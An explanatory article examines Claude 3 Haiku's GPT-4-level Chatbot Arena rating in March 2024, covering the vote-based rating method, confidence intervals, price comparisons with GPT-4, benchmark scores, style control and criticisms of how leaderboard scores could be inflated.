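# Claude 3 Haiku's GPT-4-level rating on Chatbot Arena in March 2024

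## What did the leaderboard show in March 2024?

Claude 3 Haiku ranked between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the 26 March 2024 update to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI chat models by people's blind votes. Haiku was the smallest and cheapest model in the newest line from Anthropic, a rival AI company. Voters liked it slightly better than the June 2023 version of GPT-4, about as well as the original from March 2023, and clearly less than the versions OpenAI had released since.

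### The models

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to answer questions and write prose and code. OpenAI released it in March 2023. Chatbot Arena opened on 3 May 2023 and added GPT-4 a week later. According to the technology site ITC.ua, some version of GPT-4 held the top spot from then until the update of 26 March 2024. *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking*, an article in Tom's Guide, observed that GPT-4 had led for so long that people called any model with similar scores "GPT-4-class".

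By March 2024, there were several versions of GPT-4. Developers can request a specific version from OpenAI by its name, which includes four digits for the month and day. GPT-4-0314 is the original, and GPT-4-0613 took over from it in June 2023. GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview, from November 2023 and January 2024, belong to a later generation that OpenAI sold as GPT-4 Turbo.

Anthropic announced Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 in three sizes, from least to most capable: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. It released Opus and Sonnet that day and said Haiku would follow soon, according to the announcement reprinted in AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024). The same day, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* (2024) that Anthropic's own test scores for Opus were consistently higher than GPT-4's, and that no other model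 had achieved this in the year since GPT-4 came out.

Haiku followed on 13 March, according to *Claude 3 Haiku*, a reference page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. In its release post, Anthropic recommended the model to businesses that needed to process long documents or answer customers quickly, and said it cost half as much as other models "in its performance tier". The post doesn't name those models, but on Willison's price list of 4 March, the model with twice Haiku's input price was GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cheap model OpenAI sold below GPT-4.

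### From votes to ratings

LMSYS, a research group with members at Berkeley, Stanford and San Diego, ran Chatbot Arena in 2024. A visitor to the site types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two models side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the better answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. To keep the vote blind, LMSYS also filters out conversations that contain a model's or company's name (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

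By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English. The conversations were short, averaging 1.3 turns, with an average prompt of 95 tokens and an average answer of 269. A token is a unit of text that is, on average, slightly shorter than an English word.

A pile of such votes does not amount to a ranking, because no two models have faced the same opponents equally often. LMSYS gets from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It assigns each AI model a single number for its strength, and it assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their two numbers:

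P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the strengths of A and B. A computer then searches for the set of strengths under which the votes people actually cast would have been most probable. The site does not draw all pairs equally often: it favours pairs whose order is still uncertain. So Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the chance that its pair would come up, which stops the frequent pairings from dominating the result.

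Until December 2023 LMSYS had used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts a player's rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline. A fixed version of an AI model does neither, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the blog post that announced the switch, gives this as the reason for a method in which the order of the games is irrelevant. The name "Elo" stuck to the ratings anyway, and so did the chess scale, on which a gap between two models translates into an expected share of the vote:

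expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Two models with equal ratings are each expected to win half the time. A model 400 points ahead has ten-to-one odds of winning, or about a 91% chance. These odds depend only on the gap between the ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change them. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a reanalysis of the Arena's vote log, sets GPT-4-0613 at 1000 points. The March 2024 leaderboard had it at 1158, and neither figure is more correct.

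An expected share counts a tie as half a win for each side, so it looks more decisive than the votes were. In the log that Chen and colleagues studied, which runs to August 2024, 18.7% of votes were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad", which they also count as half a win for each side. If a model had an expected share of 53% and its battles ended undecided at the log's overall rate, voters would prefer it in about 35% of battles, prefer its opponent in about 29%, and pick neither in the remaining 36%.

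### The table of 26 March

Tom's Guide printed the top of the updated leaderboard. The last column here applies the formula to Haiku's gap with each model.

| Rank | Model | Arena rating | Votes | Haiku's expected share against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude 3 Opus | 1253 | 33,250 | 40% |
| 1 | GPT-4-1106-preview | 1251 | 54,141 | 40% |
| 1 | GPT-4-0125-preview | 1248 | 34,825 | 40% |
| 4 | Gemini Pro (Google) | 1203 | 12,476 | 47% |
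| 4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1198 | 32,761 | 47% |
| 6 | GPT-4-0314 | 1185 | 33,499 | 49% |
| 7 | **Claude 3 Haiku** | **1179** | **18,776** | – |
| 8 | GPT-4-0613 | 1158 | 51,860 | 53% |
| 8 | Mistral Large (Mistral) | 1157 | 26,734 | 53% |

Haiku was rated 21 points above GPT-4-0613, which implies an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−21/400)), or 53%. It was 6 points below GPT-4-0314, which implies 49%, and 72 points below GPT-4-1106-preview (GPT-4 Turbo), which implies 40%. Haiku would therefore be expected to win or tie many battles even against GPT-4 Turbo, the best GPT-4 on the list. But it trailed GPT-4 Turbo by more than three times its lead over GPT-4-0613.

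Haiku's rating is based on a sample of 18,776 votes, and a different sample of that size would have produced a slightly different rating. LMSYS therefore calculates a confidence interval for each rating, a range that allows for this chance variation. The intervals also determine the ranks. Under the rule that Chiang and colleagues set out, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own. Models whose intervals overlap can share a rank, which is why the table has three models in first place.

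Tom's Guide left out the confidence intervals, but the vote counts allow an estimate. For a model that wins about half its battles, the standard error of the Bradley-Terry strength is about 2/√n, where n is the number of votes. Multiplying by 400/ln 10 (about 174) converts this to the chess scale, where the 95% margin is roughly ±680/√n points. That is 5 points for Haiku, 4 for GPT-4-0314 and 3 for GPT-4-0613. Haiku's interval then runs from about 1174 to 1184. This is well above GPT-4-0613's interval, which ends near 1161, but overlaps with GPT-4-0314's, which starts near 1181. Haiku's lead over GPT-4-0613 therefore looks solid, but Haiku and GPT-4-0314 may have been level.

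This probably also explains why press reports disagree about Haiku's place. Tom's Guide ranks it seventh in its table but joint sixth in its text, while Jeffrey's *GPT-4 loses its position as "best" LLM to Claude-3 in LMSYS benchmark* ranks it seventh. Haiku is seventh counting down the rows, but its estimated overlap with GPT-4-0314 would make it joint sixth under the rule for shared ranks. The same estimate reproduces the table's shared first, fourth and eighth places, which is some reason to trust it. The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since addressed this kind of confusion by printing both a raw rank without ties and a "rank spread" from the best to the worst place that the intervals allow. By this estimate, Haiku's raw rank would be seventh and its spread sixth to seventh.

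### Why there were two GPT-4s to compare with

The older version of GPT-4 had the higher rating, which surprised even LMSYS. LMSYS had at first pooled the votes for both versions under the name "GPT-4", but separated them in December 2023 because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that whatever it rates stays the same. GPT-4-0314 was rated 1201 and GPT-4-0613 was rated 1152, a 49-point gap that corresponds to an expected 57% share of head-to-head votes for the older version.

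LMSYS offered three possible explanations. The Arena's users or their questions might have changed after the summer of 2023. The comparison might be unfair, because GPT-4-0314 had left the Arena when OpenAI's service switched to the new version on 27 June, and so had not been compared with models added later. Or people might really prefer the older version. To find out, LMSYS put GPT-4-0314 back into the Arena, and its results held up over the first 1,000 new votes.

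By March 2024, GPT-4-0314 had 33,499 votes and the gap had shrunk to 27 points. The first two explanations may account for part of the original gap, but both versions had faced the same new models and the same public for months, so the third probably explains the rest. Neither version seems to have changed while keeping the same name. Chen and colleagues checked for such changes by tracking the length of each model's answers, and for both GPT-4 versions they found a trend of about 0.1% a month over thirteen months, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

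In March 2024, the claim that Haiku was "as good as GPT-4" could refer to at least three versions of GPT-4. The votes firmly supported the claim for GPT-4-0613, tentatively supported it for GPT-4-0314, and did not support it for GPT-4 Turbo.

### The first reactions

LMSYS announced the update on Twitter and singled out Haiku, writing that the small model had "impressed all, even reaching GPT-4 level by our user preference", as quoted by Tom's Guide. The phrase "by our user preference" limits the claim to what voters liked. Jeffrey's article omits that limit and describes seventh place as "graduating" Haiku to the GPT-4 class, without specifying which version of GPT-4. Both Jeffrey and Tom's Guide also call Haiku a "local size" model, comparable to Google's Gemini Nano, which is small enough to run on a phone. But Anthropic's release post offers Haiku only as an online service.

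The software developer Nick Dobos was more exact. His post, which ITC.ua reproduces, opened with "The king is dead" in honour of Opus and said that Haiku beat "GPT-4 0613 & Mistral large", which he called insane given how cheap and fast it was. Both comparisons match the table. His claim about Haiku had stronger statistical support than his opening line, because Haiku led GPT-4-0613 by 21 points, whereas Opus led GPT-4-1106-preview by only 2, well within the margin of error. By 12 April, a new version of GPT-4 had retaken first place, according to The Decoder's *Updated GPT-4 is ahead of Claude 3 Opus in the Chatbot Arena* (2024).

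Willison gave the news site Ars Technica a cooler assessment, which he repeats on his blog in *The king is dead* (Willison, 2024). He was pleased that the best models, "Opus for advanced tasks, Haiku for cost and efficiency", now came from a company other than OpenAI. But he pointed out that GPT-4 was over a year old, and that "it took that year for anyone else to catch up". The Decoder wrote that Haiku was as good as the first GPT-4 "if the LMSys crowd is right". Later tests of the two models provide direct evidence on whether the crowd was right.

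The opening post of *Thoughts on GPT-3.5-Turbo vs. Claude 3 Haiku*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives Haiku the less generous label of "GPT-3.75-Turbo" level. The poster had switched to Haiku, found it outstanding for its price, and complained that OpenAI had neglected its own cheap models. Like LMSYS, the poster based the label on Arena ratings: 1181 for Haiku, 1104 for the latest GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 1251 to 1261 for GPT-4 Turbo. Halfway between the two OpenAI models is 1180. LMSYS and the poster agreed on Haiku's rating to within two points, but LMSYS compared it with the GPT-4 of 2023, while the poster compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI was selling as its best model in the spring of 2024.

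## How much cheaper was Haiku than GPT-4?

In March 2024, GPT-4 cost 120 times as much as Haiku per token of input and 48 times as much per token of output. A customer's overall price ratio fell between those two figures, depending on the mix of input and output.

### The list prices

AI companies publish a list price for each model, usually in dollars per million tokens, with separate prices for input (the text a customer sends) and output (the text the model writes). OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4, or $30/$60 for short. Anthropic charged $0.25/$1.25 for Haiku.

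These figures come from Willison's price list of 4 March, and OpenAI's pages match it. When GPT-4 was new, OpenAI listed it at $0.03/$0.06 per thousand tokens, which equals $30/$60 per million. The $30/$60 price also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4*, a reference page that covers both GPT-4-0314 and GPT-4-0613, so the gap with Haiku is the same for either version. That page also lists o3-mini, a model from January 2025, so GPT-4's price had not changed almost two years after its launch.

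On the day Haiku was released, Willison's *llm-claude-3 0.3* listed its price as $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens. Anthropic's release post didn't give a price per token, but it said one dollar would pay for the analysis of 400 Supreme Court cases. At Willison's listed price, a dollar buys four million input tokens, or 10,000 per case. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, that is about 7,500 words, a believable length for a court opinion.

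### From two ratios to one

A blended price averages the input and output prices, with weights that stand for a customer's mix of the two. With three parts input to one part output, the blended prices are:

GPT-4: (3 × $30 + $60) / 4 = $37.50

Haiku: (3 × $0.25 + $1.25) / 4 = $0.50

GPT-4 cost 75 times as much as Haiku on this blend. With one part input to three parts output, GPT-4's price is $52.50 and Haiku's is $1.00, so the ratio drops to 52.5. The table adds OpenAI's two other main chat models of the time, with each price as a multiple of Haiku's in brackets.

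| Model | Input | Output | Blend, 3 input : 1 output | Blend, 1 input : 3 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (8K) | $30 (120×) | $60 (48×) | $37.50 (75×) | $52.50 (52.5×) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $10 (40×) | $30 (24×) | $15 (30×) | $25 (25×) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.50 (2×) | $1.50 (1.2×) | $0.75 (1.5×) | $1.25 (1.25×) |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | **$0.25** | **$1.25** | **$0.50** | **$1.00** |

Anthropic claimed that Haiku cost half as much as its peers. Compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo, that was true only for input, while Haiku's output was 17% cheaper. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) had announced a cut in GPT-3.5 Turbo's price in January.

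The weights matter because output cost twice as much as input on GPT-4 but five times as much on Haiku. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the 1:5 ratio for businesses, which often send long prompts. Haiku's advantage was therefore greatest for customers who sent a lot of text and wanted little back. If s is the share of tokens that are input, the ratio of GPT-4's price to Haiku's is:

(60 − 30s) / (1.25 − s)

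Summarizing a 7,000-token contract in 300 tokens would have cost 22.8 cents with GPT-4 and about 0.2 cents with Haiku, a ratio of 107. The average exchange on Chatbot Arena, with 95 tokens in and 269 out, would have cost 1.9 cents and 0.036 cents, a ratio of 53. Haiku's price advantage was therefore near its smallest in the kind of short chats where voters liked the two models about equally.

Blended prices cause confusion when people quote them without saying whether input or output has the larger weight. Arena (2026) has a column headed "Blended price $/M (3:1)", which showed $32 for Claude Fable 5.2 on 22 November 2026. *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (Willison, 2026) lists that model at $8/$40, which blends to $32 if output has three times the weight of input, but $16 if the weights are reversed. Arena's figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon also fit only the output-heavy version.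 Under the label "3:1", GPT-4 could therefore be 75 times as expensive as Haiku if input has the larger weight, or 52.5 times if output does.

### A $1.2 million budget

Anand (2024) told a business forum in May that switching from GPT-4 to Haiku could shrink a $1.2 million AI budget to $10,000. That figure divides the budget by 120, the ratio of the two models' input prices, so it is right only if the whole bill is for input. The new bill would be $16,000 on the input-heavy blend, about $23,000 on the output-heavy blend, and $25,000 for output alone. Anand's figure is therefore too low by a factor of up to 2.5, but even a $25,000 bill is a saving of 98%.

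A bigger problem is that the comparison starts with a company still spending $1.2 million on the original GPT-4 in May 2024. By then OpenAI had been selling GPT-4 Turbo for six months. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* describes the model as "a cheaper, better version of GPT-4". According to OpenAI, over 70% of requests from GPT-4 customers had already moved to it by January.

On the input-heavy blend, switching from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo would have cut that company's bill to $480,000. Switching from GPT-4 Turbo to Haiku, which was rated lower, would have cut it to $16,000. The company could thus have made about 61% of the total saving by staying with OpenAI and using a model that voters preferred to GPT-4. GPT-4 cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-4 Turbo, which cost 30 times as much as Haiku, and together these account for the 75-fold gap.

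Anand's own post makes GPT-4 look like an even odder starting point. It lists four models that no other popular model beat on both cost and Arena rating. The list includes Haiku and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had just released, but not GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. Anand noted that GPT-4o cost half as much as GPT-4 Turbo at similar quality. At GPT-4o's price, a customer could have cut the $1.2 million to $240,000 without leaving OpenAI.

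### What a price per token leaves out

Haiku could also handle longer documents than the old GPT-4, and it accepted images, which the old GPT-4 did not. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. The standard GPT-4's was 8,192 tokens, or about 6,100 words, so a 10,000-token court case would not have fitted. Haiku's was 200,000 tokens, which SiliconANGLE (2024) put at around 150,000 words, or more than 500 pages. OpenAI also sold a version of GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window, but at twice the standard price, or 240 times Haiku's price for input. GPT-4 Turbo, with a 128,000-token window, was the sensible choice for long documents, and its input price was 40 times Haiku's.

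Each company has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so the same page may produce more tokens with one model than with another. OpenAI's rule of thumb and SiliconANGLE's figure for Haiku both come to 750 words per thousand tokens, but these are round numbers. If Haiku's tokenizer produced 20% more tokens than GPT-4's from the same text, the ratio of 75 would fall to 62.5, a smaller change than the one from reversing the weights.

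The 75-fold gap is good evidence about what developers had to pay but weak evidence about how much less computing Haiku needed, because a model's list price can differ from what it costs to run. OpenAI kept GPT-4 at $30/$60 while it sold a better model for less than half as much on the input-heavy blend, so by March 2024 the old price may have had little to do with GPT-4's running costs. A company can also price a model low to win customers.

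### Haiku's price since 2024

The later Haiku models show that price can follow cost only loosely. All of them have kept the 1:5 ratio of input price to output price, so the relative price of any two Haiku models is the same however input and output tokens are weighted.

| From | Model | List price | Compared with Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.25/$1.25 | – |
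| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | $1/$5 | 4× |
| December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, after a cut | $0.80/$4 | 3.2× |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1/$5 | 4× |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10/$0.50 | 0.4× |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5, longer prompts | $0.50/$2.50 | 2× |

Willison (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, had expected the new model to replace Claude 3 Haiku at the same price. Instead, Anthropic quadrupled the price. It said that the new model had beaten Claude 3 Opus on many benchmarks in final testing, and that it had raised the price "to reflect its increase in intelligence" (quoted in Tech.co's *Anthropic’s New Claude Haiku AI Tool Has Increased in Price Already*, 2024). It did not cite higher costs. A month later, Anthropic cut the price by 20%.

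Although this decision raised the price of the product line fourfold, it lowered the price of matching Claude 3 Opus on those benchmarks. Opus cost $15/$75, and eight months after it came out, customers could get that performance for a fifteenth of the price. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with Haiku 4.5, which, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, was about as good at coding as Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model released five months earlier, at a third of the cost.

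These gains went to customers who wanted more capability. Customers content with Claude 3 Haiku could at first ignore the price increases, because Anthropic still sold it at $0.25/$1.25 in October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*). Then Anthropic withdrew it from its own platforms on 20 April 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* recommended Haiku 4.5 as the replacement, at four times the price, and this was the cheapest Haiku on those platforms until Haiku 5.5 arrived in October. Customers could switch to another company's model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which cost $0.15 per million input tokens, but those who stayed with Anthropic paid more for work that the old model had done well enough.

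Haiku 5.5 is finally cheaper than the original Haiku was in 2024, but only for shorter prompts, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*. For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, it costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, which is 300 times less than GPT-4 cost on input and 120 times less on output. A 150,000-token prompt costs 7.5 cents, up from 3.75 cents with the original Haiku. Willison points out that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Meta's Muse Ember have the same prices for shorter prompts. He also warns that prices per token have become a poor guide to what a task costs, because recent models write very different amounts of reasoning before they answer.

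OpenAI has withdrawn both of the GPT-4 versions that voters compared with Haiku. It shut down GPT-4-0314 on 26 March 2026, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4-0613. *OpenAI API models*, on the tracking site endoflife.date, confirms that GPT-4 ended on that date, and OpenAI no longer lists a price for it. Claude 3 Haiku lasted longer on some other companies' clouds. Google planned to drop it on 23 August 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*, and Amazon sets its own date.

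## Was Haiku as capable as GPT-4?

Haiku was probably not as capable as GPT-4. It came close on tests of reading, mathematics and short coding tasks, but it had considerably less knowledge, and it scored about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo on an index that combines many tests. The Arena's order has since reversed, and Haiku now ranks below both of the GPT-4 versions from 2023.

### Fixed tests

A benchmark scores every model's answers to the same questions by a fixed rule. Epoch AI, a research institute, collected benchmark scores for a study of AI prices. LLM Stats' *GPT-4 vs Claude 3 Haiku* (2026), a page on a comparison site, covers a wider set of benchmarks. All scores here are percentages.

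| Test | Haiku, Epoch AI | GPT-4-0314, Epoch AI | Haiku, LLM Stats | GPT-4, LLM Stats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71 | 86 | 75.2 | 86.4 |
| GPQA (PhD-level science) | 33 | 33 | 33.3 | 35.7 |
| HumanEval (short coding tasks) | 77 | 67 | 75.9 | 67.0 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | – | – | 85.9 | 95.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | – | – | 38.9 | 42.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | – | – | 78.4 | 80.9 |
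| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | – | – | 75.1 | 74.5 |

The clearest difference is in general knowledge. On Epoch AI's figures, Haiku scored 71% on MMLU, compared with 86% for GPT-4-0314 and 68% for OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. LLM Stats lists a higher score for Haiku, perhaps because of different prompts, but it is still 11 points below GPT-4's.

The tie on GPQA means little. Epoch AI had no GPQA result for GPT-4-0314 and assumed it would match GPT-4-0613, because the two versions performed similarly on many other benchmarks. The questions are also multiple choice with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Both models did only somewhat better than that, so the test was too hard to distinguish them. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own GPQA scores at around 3 points. GPT-4 Turbo, by comparison, scored 50.

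Haiku's ten-point win over GPT-4 on HumanEval is weak evidence that it was the better programmer, because GPT-3.5 Turbo also beat GPT-4 there, by 71 to 67. GPT-3.5 Turbo trailed GPT-4 by 18 points on MMLU and by 80 points on the Arena, which suggests that either HumanEval is a poor guide to coding ability or the figure of 67 understates what GPT-4 could do.

Epoch AI also combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

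| Model | Index | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 127.6 | 124.9–131.5 |
| GPT-4-0314 | 125.8 | 121.4–133.4 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 121.7 | 118.4–125.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 118.0 | 112.6–122.2 |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | **117.3** | **113.5–120.6** |

Haiku is 8.6 points below the original GPT-4, and their intervals nearly touch but do not overlap. It is 4.5 points below GPT-4-0613, but those intervals overlap, so that deficit is likely but not certain. Haiku also scores below 122.8, the midpoint between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo in the table, so by this measure the forum poster who called it "GPT-3.75-Turbo" was too generous.

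A well-known weakness of benchmarks is that developers may train on the questions, by accident or otherwise. Epoch AI thinks tuning models to benchmarks has become more common since 2024. But Haiku is a year newer than GPT-4-0314, so this problem would more likely have inflated Haiku's scores than GPT-4's, and it does not explain why Haiku scored lower.

### What the votes miss

An Arena vote records which answer a person liked better. If both models can write a decent cover letter, the vote depends on tone and layout and doesn't reflect even a large difference in knowledge. The typical exchange was a single short question and answer. About a third of prompts in November 2025 counted as hard and only 5.5% as expert-level, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). A voter who asks a factual question because they don't know the answer is also less able to notice a confident mistake.

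The prompts reflect who uses the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the Arena, notes that its users lean towards software developers. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions concerned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes. Chinese prompts rose from 5–7% of the total in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, the month Haiku debuted and the Arena introduced a separate Chinese leaderboard.

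The Arena doesn't test some strengths that would have helped Haiku's rating. The site caps prompts at 12,000 characters, or roughly 3,000 tokens, so Haiku's much larger context window gave it no advantage with voters.

There is still a good case for the Arena. It covers the open-ended requests that most people make of chatbots, which multiple-choice tests do not, and it has no answer key for a developer to train a model on. Chiang and colleagues reported in the paper that introduced the Arena that crowd votes agreed well with expert votes.

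Microsoft's small model Phi-4 shows how far votes and tests can diverge. It scored 53 on GPQA against Haiku's 33, and it has 131 on the Epoch index against Haiku's 117. Yet on Arena in November 2026 it ranked 331st, three places below Haiku. Voters probably overlook some of what Phi-4 can do, and Phi-4 is probably somewhat better at tests than at conversation. A customer would have reason to trust the votes when choosing a chatbot and the tests when choosing a science tutor.

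### Length and formatting

Voters also tend to prefer longer answers and, to a lesser degree, answers with headings, lists and bold text. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced a correction for these preferences called style control, partly in response to users who wondered why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude models so low.

The method extends the Bradley-Terry formula. The chance that A beats B now depends on their strengths, a and b, and on a measure z of how much longer A's answer is:

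P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − c·z))

The number c stands for how much voters care about length. The computer estimates it from the votes at the same time as the strengths, so that a model no longer gets credit in its rating for wins that length alone would predict. LMSYS measures length in relative terms:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

By this measure, a 20-token difference counts for much more between short answers (0.33 for 40 tokens against 20) than between long ones (0.02 for 520 against 500). LMSYS measures differences in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages in the same way, then rescales all the results so that length and formatting are comparable.

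Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling followed the usual method, in which one unit is a standard deviation, an answer one unit longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time between otherwise equal models. That advantage equals 43 points on the Arena's scale, twice Haiku's lead over GPT-4-0613 in March 2024. A moderate difference in typical length could therefore have produced that entire lead.

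Whether it did is less clear, because LMSYS published before-and-after ranks for only 20 leading models, which did not include Haiku or the 2023 versions of GPT-4. Haiku was both a small model and a Claude model, and the results for those two groups point in opposite directions. Small models fell, with GPT-4o mini going from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude models rose, with Claude 3 Opus going from 16th to 10th.

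Style control can also overcorrect. An answer may be longer because it includes the reasoning that makes it right, and the method then removes credit for substance as well as padding. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it wanted to run randomized trials to settle the matter.

### Could the ratings have been gamed?

The most detailed criticism of the Arena came in 2025 from Singh and colleagues, some of whom work at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard. They combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 battles directly from the site in early 2025 to find out which unreleased models companies were testing there.

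The Arena let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues found 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. This practice inflates ratings even if all the versions are equally good, because the company can pick the one that scored highest by chance. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which got 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions got 1059 and 1097. Their simulations give inconsistent figures for the benefit: about 100 points from ten versions in the paper's summary, but about 50 points from twenty in the detailed account.

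A second complaint was that some companies received much more of the Arena's data than others. A company that serves its own model to the Arena can collect every prompt users send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with openly available weights together accounted for less than 30%.

To measure the effect of Arena data, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different data mixtures and tested them on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The one trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%, a gain equivalent to about 200 points on the Arena's scale, while its MMLU score was 65.9, compared with 66.5 without Arena data. The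 judge was an AI rather than a crowd, and a model that starts with no chat data of this kind has more to gain than a commercial one. Still, this is strong evidence that a developer can greatly increase a model's appeal to Arena users without making it more knowledgeable.

The operators, by then called LMArena, rejected the study's conclusions. They described private testing as a legitimate way to find out which version people prefer, according to The Decoder. They answered the complaint about unequal exposure by saying that they show the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give users a better experience. But in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena also thanked the critics and promised improvements. In September 2025 the site began to mark the score of any model that had been tested anonymously as "preliminary" until it received enough new votes after release.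 This is a sensible remedy for lucky scores because the luck does not carry over to new votes.

Private testing probably had little effect on Haiku's rating in March 2024. The evidence for it comes from a year later, and Singh and colleagues name Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon as the main beneficiaries, not Anthropic. Haiku's rating also rested on almost 19,000 votes, so luck could have raised it only slightly. Even if Anthropic had entered ten identical copies, each with that many votes, and kept the highest-rated one, it would have gained only about 4 points on average.

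Access to Arena data is a more serious possibility. GPT-4-0314 came out before the Arena existed, so OpenAI could not have trained it on Arena prompts, and GPT-4-0613 came out only six weeks after the site opened. Haiku came out ten months after the opening, and Anthropic's older Claude 1 had been receiving prompts on the site. It is not known whether Anthropic used those prompts, but Haiku is the most likely of the three models to have benefited from data on what Arena users ask.

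Dishonest or careless votes could also have distorted the ratings, since Arena was an open website. In September 2025, it began to filter out users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In March 2024, about 570 of Haiku's votes, or 3% of the total, would have had to change from wins to losses to erase its 21-point lead over GPT-4-0613. About 160 changes from losses to wins would have closed its 6-point gap to GPT-4-0314, and about 100 changed votes would have erased Opus's 2-point lead over GPT-4 Turbo for first place. A few bad votes therefore probably could not have erased Haiku's lead over GPT-4-0613, but they could have changed its exact position relative to GPT-4-0314.

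### The reversal

On 22 November 2026, Arena ranked GPT-4-0314 at 307, GPT-4-0613 at 318 and Claude 3 Haiku at 328 out of 427 models. Four days earlier, the three were in the same order, each five places higher. Haiku's fall from seven rows below the top to about a hundred from the bottom is normal for a model from 2024, but its drop below GPT-4-0613 is surprising.

Comparing ten models from the March 2024 leaderboard helps to show what moved. The ratings are those that Tom's Guide printed.

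| Model | Rating, March 2024 | Rank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1253 | 268 |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 1251 | 284 |
| GPT-4-0125-preview | 1248 | 283 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1198 | 313 |
| GPT-4-0314 | 1185 | 307 |
| **Claude 3 Haiku** | **1179** | **328** |
| GPT-4-0613 | 1158 | 318 |
| Mistral Large | 1157 | 334 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1148 | 341 |
| Mistral Medium | 1145 | 350 |

The order is mostly the same. Haiku is still ahead of Mistral Large, Qwen and Mistral Medium, but the two GPT-4s from 2023 have moved up. GPT-4-0314 has overtaken Claude 3 Sonnet, and GPT-4-0613, which was level with Mistral Large, has overtaken both it and Haiku. The two versions of GPT-4 Turbo have also swapped places, but they had been only 3 points apart.

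The new gaps are probably small in rating points. The 15th model on the list has 1493 points and Granite 4.1 8B, which appears to be 294th, has 1305, an average drop of about two-thirds of a point per place. If the spacing is similar further down, GPT-4-0613 leads Haiku by about 7 points and GPT-4-0314 leads it by about 14, which gives them expected vote shares of 51% and 52% against Haiku. The spacing could well be wider near the bottom, but the votes still suggest that people would find it hard to rank Haiku against the old GPT-4s in everyday chat.

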